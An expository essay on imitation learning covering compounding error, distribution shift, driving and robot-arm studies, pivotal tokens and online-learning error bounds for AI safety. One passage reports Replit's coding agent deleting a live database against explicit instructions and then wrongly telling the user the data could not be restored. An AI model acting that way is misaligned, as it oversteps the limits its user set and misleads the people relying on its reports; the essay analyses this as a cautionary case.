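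That improves the theory, but it offers limited reassurance because the divergence of the best policy the network can represent is summed over all decisions. If that policy is off by a millionth of a nat per decision, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe over a million decisions is still 63%, and no amount of data will lower it.

Real demonstrators also slip, and a developer may want the imitator not to copy the slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy but, with a fixed probability at each step, takes an action from a noise distribution instead. Without other information, the number of recordings needed to match the good policy can grow exponentially with run length once the demonstrator averages more than about one slip per run. With a 1% chance of a slip per decision and 1,000 decisions per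 run, only about one recording in 23,000 is free of slips.

If the learner knows the noise distribution, it can reduce this to growth with the square of the run length by querying the same unreliable demonstrator in situations the learner reaches. So the finding that queries don't help in general depends on clean demonstrations. An imitator that only has to do as well as the demonstrator, mistakes included, doesn't face this difficulty.

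### Steering angles

Everything so far assumes that the imitator has a good chance of choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. That is reasonable for words and mouse clicks, but not for a steering angle. If the demonstrator turns the wheel 12.3 degrees and the imitator turns it 12.3001, this is a mistake under the 0-1 error, and the KL divergence between two such deterministic policies is infinite. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner with $n$ samples gets within about $1/n$ of the right action everywhere but has an expected 0-1 error of 100%. The theorem of Foster and colleagues still holds here, but its bound is larger than $R$ and therefore uninformative.

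For continuous actions, it is more useful to ask how far off each action is and whether the difference grows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially even in a *stable* system, meaning one where the effect of any push shrinks exponentially over time. They construct a family of problems in which the system and the demonstrator are both smooth, the system is stable with or without the demonstrator's control, and the actions are easy to learn accurately from recordings. For any learning method that produces a "simple" imitator, at least one of these problems makes the imitator's error when it runs for $T$ steps at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the achievable training error, up to a cap. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

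The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. Each has two coordinates, and the recordings show how the demonstrator acts when the second one varies, but not what to do if the first drifts away from zero. Without control, this drift dies away in both systems. In one of them, it does so because the second coordinate counteracts it. But the demonstrator's recorded actions cancel that effect, so an imitator that copies them removes the correction that would have stopped the drift.

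The imitator must then correct the drift without information about which system it is in. Let $a$ be its response to one unit of drift. For one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies the drift by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.95$ in the second. The demonstrators remove the drift in one step, using $a=-1.2$ in the first system and $a=0.95$ in the second. The best compromise, $a=-0.125$, still makes the drift grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps. The small initial drift comes from an imperfectly learned first action.

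Here "simple" means that the imitator responds smoothly to the current state alone and any randomness in its actions doesn't depend on the state. The learner also isn't given a description of how the system responds to actions. With one, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Some more complicated imitators escape this particular construction, including ones that use *action chunking*, which means committing to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes part of the benefit to predicting actions from earlier states, and proves that merely acting on delayed observations gives the same reduction in compounding error.

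If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the error in the worst case. The error can then double at every step, making it about a million times larger after 20 steps unless it reaches its maximum first. But the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the run length if the demonstrator is smooth, its states are spread widely enough, for example by small random disturbances, and it brings the system back each time. The recordings then include examples of how to correct drift.

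Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, connect the two sets of results by rounding continuous actions to a finite list, so that log loss is meaningful again. The rounding error grows only polynomially with run length if the system is stable and similar states lead to nearly the same probabilities over the rounded actions. The second condition is stronger than ordinary smoothness, because they show that errors can still grow exponentially when a policy's actions change gradually with the state.

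Other work suggests that stability can't be assumed. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that in a standard plasma model, an arbitrarily small cloning loss can lead to a large-scale blow-up, even though the system is exponentially stable when the demonstrator controls it. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracks how errors spread from individual states and finds few that are clearly stable. Where it could determine the rate, errors commonly grew. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds a position-controlled robot's chance of failure using the validation loss multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors, so a robot with a lower loss can be more likely to fail.

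These results matter less for an imitator of an office worker, because it mostly chooses among keys and buttons. A mouse click that lands a pixel away from the worker's usually has the same effect, unless it crosses the edge of a button.

### When the world changes

Now suppose the imitator makes no mistakes that lead it astray, but the company switches banks. The old bank's website showed a certain fraud warning once in a billion recorded decisions, pooled from thousands of workers. The new bank's website shows it once in a thousand. The workers always stop when they see it, but the imitator always clicks through.

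Let $e(s)$ be the imitator's error rate in situation $s$, and let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ and $d_{\text{use}}(s)$ be how often that situation occurs in training and in use. If the right action in each situation stays the same, the average error in use is

$$\sum_s d_{\text{use}}(s)\,e(s)\;=\;\sum_s d_{\text{train}}(s)\,\frac{d_{\text{use}}(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}\,e(s)$$

The average error in use is the training error with each situation's contribution multiplied by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. For the fraud warning, that ratio is a million. Clicking through the warning adds one billionth to the training error, which nobody would notice if the total were one in a million. In use it adds one in a thousand, so the average error rises about a thousandfold. At 125,000 decisions a year, the imitator would click through about 125 fraud warnings.

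An average training error of $\varepsilon$ limits the error in a situation $s$ to $\varepsilon/d_{\text{train}}(s)$, where $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ is the probability of $s$ in the training distribution. If the warning has a probability of one in a billion, the average error would have to be no higher than one in 100 billion to guarantee that the imitator handles it correctly 99% of the time. If warnings also occur independently, a training set of a billion decisions has a 37% chance of containing none.

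If the ratio has a known maximum $C$, the error in use is at most $C$ times the training error, and researchers say that the training data *covers* the deployment distribution. Without a maximum there is no such guarantee. If a situation never occurs in training, its ratio is infinite, and an imitator that always does the wrong thing there can have the same training error as one that always does the right thing.

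The imitator's own mistakes also lead to situations with infinite ratios, such as opening the wrong employee's file. But the imitator can reach the wrong file only by first making an error on the training distribution, so $T\varepsilon$ still limits the chance of getting there. The fraud warning, however, appears even if the imitator has made no mistakes. DAgger doesn't help with the warning either, unless the developers collect new labels after the switch.

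Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that distribution shifts are inevitable in a general environment, because developers can't include every scenario in training and some scenarios don't exist yet. He also argues that a better learning algorithm wouldn't always solve the problem. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients, and one day a vase is in the way. The training data is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

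In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning on levels that always had a coin at the far right. The agent collected the coin about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies on the way. Collecting the coin and reaching the wall had fitted the training levels equally well as goals. Although this agent wasn't an imitator, recordings of a person playing those levels would have left the same ambiguity.

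Hardly any long text or full screen recurs exactly, so almost every situation in use has a training frequency of zero. Language models still do well on text they have never seen because they treat new situations like similar old ones. The ratio that matters is therefore between the frequencies of *kinds* of situation, grouped by what the imitator responds to. An imitator that has learned to stop at every warning will treat the new bank's warning like the old ones, but one that has learned to click whichever button is blue will treat it like thousands of harmless pages. Either imitator can have a low training error if both rules led to the same clicks on the old bank's website.

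## In practice, does lower prediction error mean better outcomes?

Training the same kind of imitator with more data and computing power usually lowers its prediction error and improves its results. The relationship is much weaker across different kinds of imitator, and the one with the lowest error sometimes performs worst. Most of the evidence comes from driving and robotics, where researchers can measure both prediction error and outcomes. An *open-loop* test compares the imitator's predictions with recordings of the demonstrator. A *closed-loop* test lets the imitator act, on a real machine or in a simulator, and scores what happens.

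### Driving in simulation

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The networks learned by imitating a program that knew the exact position of everything on the map. The researchers measured each network's squared steering error on recordings of the program's driving. Each network then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather it hadn't trained on.

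The correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The researchers had first discarded the half of the results with the largest errors, which probably weakened the correlation by narrowing the range of errors. But someone choosing between fairly good models would also be comparing a narrow range of errors.

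The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included random disturbances to the steering, which the demonstrator then had to correct. It reached 0.77 when they also included images from side-facing cameras, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course. These increases are what the theory of compounding error would predict.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second network usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its predictions looked much like the first network's except for a large, brief error in a turn, which barely affected its average error. Codevilla and colleagues tried weighting errors by the car's speed, a rough proxy for the stakes, but this didn't improve the correlation.

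Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative relationship between how well planners forecast human driving and how well they drive. They tested planners on 1,118 short scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. The forecasting score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches what the human driver did. The driving score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort when the planner controls the car and other cars react to it. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

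| Planner | Type | Forecasting score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 77 |

IDM is a formula from 2000 that follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. In one scenario it took a different lane from the human driver, so its forecast was badly wrong, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

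Much of the forecasting error concerned movements the car never made. The simulator's controller used only the first two seconds of each eight-second plan. When Dauner and colleagues added learned corrections to the rest of PDM-Closed's plan, its forecasting score doubled from 42 to 84 while its driving score stayed at 92. So the negative relationship partly comes from scoring predictions the controller never used. It is weaker evidence about an imitator whose error we measure on the actions it takes.

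### Improving together with scale

The best evidence that driving improves as prediction error falls comes from the self-driving car company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of a single design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. The models predict movements as a sequence of tokens and train on log loss, much as language models do. As computing power grew more than a hundredfold, the loss fell, the forecasts got closer to what people did, and the models failed in fewer scenarios when they drove in simulation.

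Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Any of these can change how a model drives without changing its average error much. If only the scale changes, errors of all kinds may shrink together, including the ones that cause crashes.

The result is encouraging, but it covers more than collisions. A scenario also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so we can't tell from the combined count how quickly collisions alone declined. At each step, the planner generated 128 possible futures and chose one close to the others, with an adjustment for progress. This should make it less likely to act on a rare bad prediction than if it had followed a single random one. The curve fitted to the failures levels off at a floor that more computing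 power wouldn't remove.

Other recent work still finds a loose relationship. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. It compared their prediction error with a driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The two error measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues on ordinary recordings had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

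Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69, from 0.61 for the best existing measure, by giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its answers varied. Estimating uncertainty by comparing several separately trained networks raised the correlation to 0.80. The weighting should work when models are uncertain in the situations that cause crashes, but it gives little weight to confident mistakes. In a test with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, unweighted action error tracked the driving score better than the weighted version.

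A more direct test checks whether a predicted path would hit something. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods, using a score that multiplies measures of collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area and progress. The score ranks the methods much as closed-loop tests do, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but with only eight methods the plausible range is wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.98. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that such scores still put some methods in the wrong order. The scores also depend on information about roads and collisions, so they aren't evidence that prediction error alone is enough.

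### When more information makes an imitator worse

Extra information can lower an imitator's prediction error while making its actions worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light can predict most braking from it without using its view of the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off, so the imitator doesn't brake. If the developers cover the light, the imitator has to learn what makes people brake.

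*Causal confusion* occurs when an imitator relies on something that correlates with the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. The demonstrator's previous action can mislead an imitator in this way. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once every ten minutes. An imitator that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, which is two decisions in 6,000. Its 0-1 error on the recordings is about 0.03%, but if it starts a trip without braking, it will never brake.

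That imitator would have infinite log loss because it is certain, but if it assigned a constant 0.03% chance to switching between braking and not braking, its average loss would be about 0.003 nats. It would then brake at random moments unrelated to pedestrians.

Dauner and colleagues found a similar pattern in real traffic data. A version of PDM-Open that was given only the car's current motion scored 69 for forecasting and 51 for driving. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the forecasting score to 72 but cut the driving score to 38. Adding the centre line of the route instead raised both scores, to 85 and 54. They didn't test whether causal confusion caused the drop in the driving score.

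De Haan and colleagues propose finding the true causes of the demonstrator's actions by letting the imitator act or by querying the demonstrator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid queries by changing a run's starting situation. Both approaches need more than ordinary recordings, because the dashboard light and the pedestrian may predict braking equally well in them.

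### The robot arm that stayed still

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared open-loop error with results on a real robot. He trained four kinds of imitator on 12 to 200 demonstrations of an arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He then ran 930 trials and measured each imitator's action error on 25 demonstrations that none of them had trained on.

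More demonstrations reduced the error and increased success for every kind of imitator. One kind, called ACT, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among imitators of the same kind trained on the same demonstrations, those with lower error didn't succeed more often.

Across different kinds of imitator, those with lower prediction error mostly had lower success rates. One version of a method called Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Part of the difference in error is due to measuring it over different numbers of future steps, from 24 for Diffusion Policy to 100 for ACT. But error was measured over 50 steps for both SmolVLA and π0.5, and after 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success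 rates were 38% and 73% respectively.

The main reason is that some of the imitators never moved the arm in many of their trials: 96% for that version of Diffusion Policy and 47% for SmolVLA. The demonstrator always moved eventually, so the recordings contained no examples of this failure. But they included the short pause before the demonstrator's first movement, when the correct prediction was to stay still. An imitator that had learned to stay still whenever it was still would predict well during that pause but never start moving.

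Cowling retrained Diffusion Policy on recordings without the pause. In matched comparisons, success rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, although the error measurements looked slightly worse. Random differences in training also affected outcomes. Four copies of SmolVLA were trained on the same 200 demonstrations and given ten trials each. Their errors differed by about 1%, but they moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 trials.

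When SmolVLA did move the arm, its error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success. Distribution shift explains some of the failures to move the arm. The trials took place in dimmer light than the recordings, and in brighter light the same Diffusion Policy models moved the arm in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2.

These results come from one task on one arm, and the most common failure, in which the arm stayed still, was harmless. An arm that smashes into the table would count as the same failure in a success rate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that low error doesn't guarantee competence than that a learner with low error can still cause a catastrophe. Repeating the last action would be much more dangerous in a car already moving at speed.

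In some robot experiments, the mismatch between prediction error and outcomes comes partly from the choice of error measure. Diffusion Policy trains by adding noise to a demonstrated action and learning to remove it. Its loss measures how well it removes the noise at every noise level, not how good its final action is. Cowling found that as training went on, this loss rose several-fold on demonstrations not used for training, while the error of the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping training when the loss was lowest would have been far too early.

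The same problem appears in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), an experiment with a chess-playing robot. With 100 demonstrations, the loss was lowest when the robot never succeeded, and it more than doubled while success rose to 10%. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which used a different type of network, also reports that success kept rising as the loss on new demonstrations increased substantially. Measuring error in the actions themselves doesn't fully solve the problem. At one point in training, the chess robot's action error was 22 to 24 millimetres for all five dataset sizes, but success after a final stage of training ranged from 8% to 48%.

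### Counting only the moments that matter

If most of a task doesn't require much precision, the average error over the whole task will hide the errors that decide whether it succeeds. For example, a robot moving a bottle has to line up its gripper carefully to grasp the bottle, but it can then carry the bottle along many paths. Carrying takes longer than grasping and varies more between demonstrations, so it contributes most of the measured error.

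In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to mark the moments in recordings that needed precision, such as grasping or inserting an object. Across 27 versions of robot imitators in simulation, the rank correlation between ordinary squared error and success was −0.61. The correlation strengthened to −0.78 when the researchers counted only errors in the marked moments, and to −0.87 when they also allowed for small timing differences and for the way robots smooth their movements.

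Choosing the imitator with the lowest ordinary error would have meant a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best imitator, while choosing by the full new measure would have selected the best one. Among models that differed only in how much data they had trained on, those with higher ordinary error tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of +0.90. This is an exception to the pattern Waymo found, although the comparison included only five models. Among models that differed only in how long they had trained, lower ordinary error always went with a higher success rate.

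Marking the critical moments gives a rough measure of how much the outcome depends on the action, a factor in the performance difference lemma that prediction error leaves out. The method helps when the critical moments are recognisable and appear in the recordings. It was less reliable when different people had made the training and test demonstrations, because their habits differed. It also can't count an error at a critical moment that the demonstrator never encountered.

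### The tokens that decide an answer

Language models also make decisions of this kind. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, defines a *pivotal token* as one that sharply changes the probability that the model will answer correctly. Developers can estimate that probability at any point by letting the model finish the answer many times and counting how often it succeeds. A pivotal token might lower it from 80% to 30%.

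Checking every token this way would be slow, so the method repeatedly divides the answer instead. If the probability of success is about the same at the beginning and end of a passage, the search skips it. Otherwise it splits the passage in two and checks each half, until it finds the single tokens responsible for the change. In an answer of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token, this would take about a dozen estimates instead of more than a thousand. The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel, for example if one lowers the probability by 40 points and a later one raises it by the same amount.

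These estimates are close to the $Q$ values in the performance difference lemma, except that the model finishes the run instead of the demonstrator. They show that a token's log loss may not reflect its effect on the outcome. In one example from the Phi-4 report, the pivotal token "negative" had a probability of 0.31, which gives a loss of 1.17 nats. Many other tokens in the answer had much lower probabilities, and so higher losses, but little effect on whether the answer was right. A harmless word with a probability of 0.05, for example, would have a loss of 3.0 nats.

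The share of tokens that are pivotal depends on how big a change counts as sharp. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects tokens by the entropy of the model's own prediction, which is often high where the reasoning could go in several directions. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked as well as training on all of them, and better for larger models. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

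The researchers chose the 20% cut-off, and it identifies tokens that are useful for training, which may not be the ones where a mistake does the most harm. A model that puts all its probability on approving a fraudulent transfer has zero entropy at that decision. Searching for pivotal tokens could catch this mistake because it uses the result, but someone has to run the task many times and check each outcome, which is easy for a maths problem but not for a real bank transfer.

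### Agents with access to live data

A single command from an agent can matter much more than a single word in a written answer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, even though he had told it not to make any changes. He got the data back, although the agent had told him that he couldn't.

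The deletion would have been permanent without a working way to restore the data, which is a safeguard outside the agent. The case shows that an agent can take a drastic action its user has forbidden, but not how often low-error imitators would do so. Nobody measured how closely this agent's predictions matched a human programmer's, or counted how many similar sessions went well. Developers train the models behind coding agents with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so a bad command isn't necessarily a failed prediction of what a person would do.

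People are also giving agents much longer tasks. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

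Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these overstate what agents can do in ordinary work, which is messier than a test with a clear right answer. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing much shorter task lengths. Even if he is right about how much agents can reliably finish, people may still leave them running for a long time.

An agent may finish a task faster or slower than a person would, so a time horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent works. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* cites Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that its Claude model could work alone for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat app. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take about 10,800 actions in 30 hours. If each action had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of such damage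 during the run would be about 10%.

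## Does a limit on total errors over time make an imitator safe?

An imitator that keeps learning after deployment can have a stronger guarantee than one that stops. In *online learning*, the learner makes a prediction, finds out the right answer and updates before the next prediction. In the expenses office, the worker would review each of the imitator's decisions afterwards and record what they would have done. Theorists can then prove a limit on the learner's total error over any number of decisions, whatever situations come up, including a new bank's website. But the limit doesn't restrict when the errors happen, and the worker's answer arrives after the imitator has acted.

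### Sixty-nine nats, for all time

Suppose the learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the worker, each of which is a complete policy. It gives each hypothesis a *prior weight*, the probability that it is correct before any evidence. The learner predicts with the weighted average of their predictions, known as a *Bayesian mixture*. After each answer from the worker, hypotheses that assigned that answer a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight.

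Let $w$ be the prior weight of the hypothesis that matches the demonstrator exactly. The mixture's probability for any sequence of actions is a sum over all the hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the true hypothesis's contribution:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t(a_t\mid s_t)\;=\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\prod_{t=1}^{T}\nu(a_t\mid s_t)\;\ge\;w\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\nu$ runs over the hypotheses, $p$ is the demonstrator's policy and $q_t$ is the mixture's prediction at decision $t$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

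$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p(a_t\mid s_t)}{q_t(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side, averaged over the demonstrator's possible actions, is the total expected KL divergence. The limit on this total doesn't depend on $T$. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) give this argument for predicting a sequence of observations in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. It works equally well for actions and requires no assumptions about where the situations come from.

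The reason is simplest when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Each nat of loss then multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. That weight starts at $w$ and can't rise above 1, so the learner's total loss is at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats.

With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is 6.9 nats, and doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 0.69. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, a natural weight for a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, the limit is about 69 nats. Over a billion decisions, the average error is then at most 0.00000007 nats per decision, and it goes to zero as the run continues.

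But a catastrophe requires far less than 69 nats. An imitator that gives a ruinous action a 99% probability on one decision uses 4.6 nats, so it could do this 15 times within the limit. Substituting $K=\ln(1/w)$ into the earlier ceiling of $1-e^{-K}$ gives $1-w$, which is within $10^{-30}$ of certainty when $w=2^{-100}$.

Describing a real person would probably take much more than 100 bits. Christiano guessed that the prior weight on the correct model of a human is below $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would put the limit above 69 trillion nats. He made this guess in the comments on Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post introducing *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The limit also rises if the worker checks only some decisions. If the worker checks a random 1%, the original limit applies to that sample, so the limit for all decisions is 100 times as high.

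### How much error is still to come

After a long period of good performance, we would like to know how much of the 69 nats of error is left. Chernov and colleagues point out that no useful guarantee exists about accuracy at a particular moment for a learner with a very broad list of hypotheses. But they do bound the total error still to come, and this bound can be far below the original limit.

One example is a sequence that repeats one random 512-by-512 colour image forever. The original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, because describing the image takes that many bits. After the learner has seen the image once, the new bound allows only a small constant number of further errors.

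For a Bayesian mixture, we can treat the current weights as a new prior and repeat the proof. If the true hypothesis now has weight $w'$, the total future error is at most $\ln(1/w')$ and the chance of catastrophe is at most $1-w'$. A weight of 99% would therefore lower the bound on that chance to 1%.

Evidence favours the true hypothesis only over hypotheses that predicted something different. Suppose a wrong hypothesis has the same prior weight as the true one and agrees with the worker about everything except the fraud warning, where it predicts clicking through. The two fit the data equally well until a warning appears, so even a million routine claims can't raise the true hypothesis's weight above 50%, and the remaining limit can't fall below 0.69 nats. If only these two hypotheses have weight left, the imitator has a 50% chance of clicking through the first warning.

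The developers also can't look up $w'$, because they don't know which hypothesis is true.

### Following one hypothesis at a time

Evaluating every hypothesis at every decision usually takes far too much computation. A learner can use less by following only the hypothesis that is currently most likely, and switching when another becomes more likely. Poland and Hutter (2004) showed in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that the error bound for this kind of learner is proportional to $1/w$ instead of $\ln(1/w)$, and that in general no better bound is possible. For $w=2^{-100}$, $1/w$ is about $10^{30}$, which is more decisions than any imitator will make.

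Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, and one of them is true. Each of the other 999 is wrong about a single decision, and no two are wrong about the same one. A learner that follows one hypothesis at a time could make 999 errors in a row if it always follows the one that is about to be wrong.

The mixture does much better. It puts a thousandth of its weight on the wrong action at the first decision, a 999th at the next, and so on, for a total log loss of 6.9 nats. If the imitator samples its actions from the mixture, it takes about 6.5 wrong actions on average. But it has only a one-in-1,000 chance of taking none, so if each wrong action is ruinous, the probability of catastrophe is exactly the ceiling of $1-w$.

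An imitator that always took the action with the most weight would avoid nearly all the errors in this example. With other lists of deterministic hypotheses, it could still make up to $\log_2(1/w)$ errors, or 100 for $w=2^{-100}$, because each error removes at least half of the remaining weight.

The $1/w$ bound can make the error look worse than it is. Poland and Hutter's *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005) describes two cases with a total error this large. In one, the error stays significant for about $1/w$ steps, which they regard as critical. In the other, the error at each step shrinks quickly, and the rest of the total comes from small errors spread over a very long time. They also note that the total can be exponentially smaller under some regularity conditions.

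Christiano thinks that training a neural network resembles searching for the single most likely hypothesis, and that efficient learning algorithms will generally run one hypothesis most of the time. If so, $1/w$ is the more relevant bound. Cohen agreed that this bound applies in principle, but said it was "pretty preposterous" that hypotheses would fail one at a time in the real world. He expected at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth to mispredict any given paragraph of text, so one observation would rule out a huge number of them.

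That seems right for the early part of training, when most wrong hypotheses are wrong about nearly everything. Christiano accepted that the logarithmic bound would hold "for a while", but wanted a proof of the argument's most important step. Training removes hypotheses that are often wrong, so the ones that survive a long training period are rarely wrong, and these could fail one at a time.

### A thousand unspent errors

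A *regret* bound, unlike the Bayesian bound, doesn't assume that one hypothesis matches the demonstrator exactly. Regret is how much worse the learner does in total than the best policy in some comparison class, such as all the policies that a given network can represent. Many online learning methods keep regret over $T$ steps within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret per step shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. But if even the best policy in the class handles fraud warnings badly, low regret doesn't ensure that the learner will handle them well.

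Christiano relied on such bounds in his plans for building safe AI, and a commenter questioned him about them under Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018). The commenter first suggested that a learner might make all the errors its bound allows during training, leaving very few for deployment. Christiano replied that this was "extremely infeasible" because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake in advance.

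The commenter then pointed out that a learner whose regret is 1,000 errors below its bound could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the guarantee. Suppose the bound is $2\sqrt{T}$ errors after $T$ decisions, or 2,000 after a million, and the imitator has by then made 1,000 more errors than the best policy. If it gets the next 1,000 decisions wrong and the best policy gets them right, its average regret rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

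Christiano agreed, but said he needed only the average. They were discussing the task of checking whether another AI is safe by looking for an input that makes it misbehave. If 1,000 attempts could fail in a row, the developers could make 1,001, which he expected to be a tiny fraction of training. A checker that fails 10% of the time wastes 10% of its attempts, but it doesn't make the other AI fail catastrophically 10% of the time.

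This is a good answer for tasks where a failed attempt does no harm and one success is enough. It doesn't apply to an imitator that moves money, and Christiano didn't claim it did. He said a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, "which will generally be impossible for catastrophic failures". The FAQ also lists worst-case guarantees first among the agenda's open problems.

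The commenter also worried that the remaining errors could occur at any time after deployment, when human feedback might be very slow compared with the AI's thinking. Christiano agreed that a change in the situations the AI faced could require new training data, but said this was true of any machine learning system. He was fairly optimistic that people could keep up, either because they would need to answer only small, simple questions or because the system could eventually work without human feedback.

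### When single decisions don't matter much

In 2021 Christiano proposed solving the problem first for settings he calls *low-stakes*, where we care very little about any small number of decisions. In these settings, we therefore care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

For a formal version, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI chooses $y$ at decision $t$ and an aligned model, one that acts as its developers intend, makes every later decision. The stakes, $\rho$, are the largest difference that one choice can make to $U_t$. The delay, $k$, is how many decisions pass before the AI has learned from a given one. If $y_t$ is the AI's choice and $y_t^*$ is the aligned model's, handing over one decision at a time, as in the performance difference lemma, gives

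$$\text{total utility lost}\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\big]$$

The goal is to keep this loss within a constant multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho k$ is the most damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect.

Suppose an imitator handles only routine claims, where the worst mistake costs $2, and retrains after every 10 decisions. With a constant of 1, the bound on its total loss over a year of 125,000 decisions is $2\times10\times354$, or about $7,100. The loss would be $250,000 if every decision went wrong, so the bound rules out most of the bad outcomes. After four years the bound has doubled, but the limit it sets on the average loss per decision has halved to less than 3 cents.

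Delayed retraining makes the bound much weaker. If the imitator retrains once a day, after every 500 decisions, the same formula gives a limit of about $354,000 for the first year, which is more than the imitator could lose. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only once $T$ is greater than $k^2$, which here takes two years.

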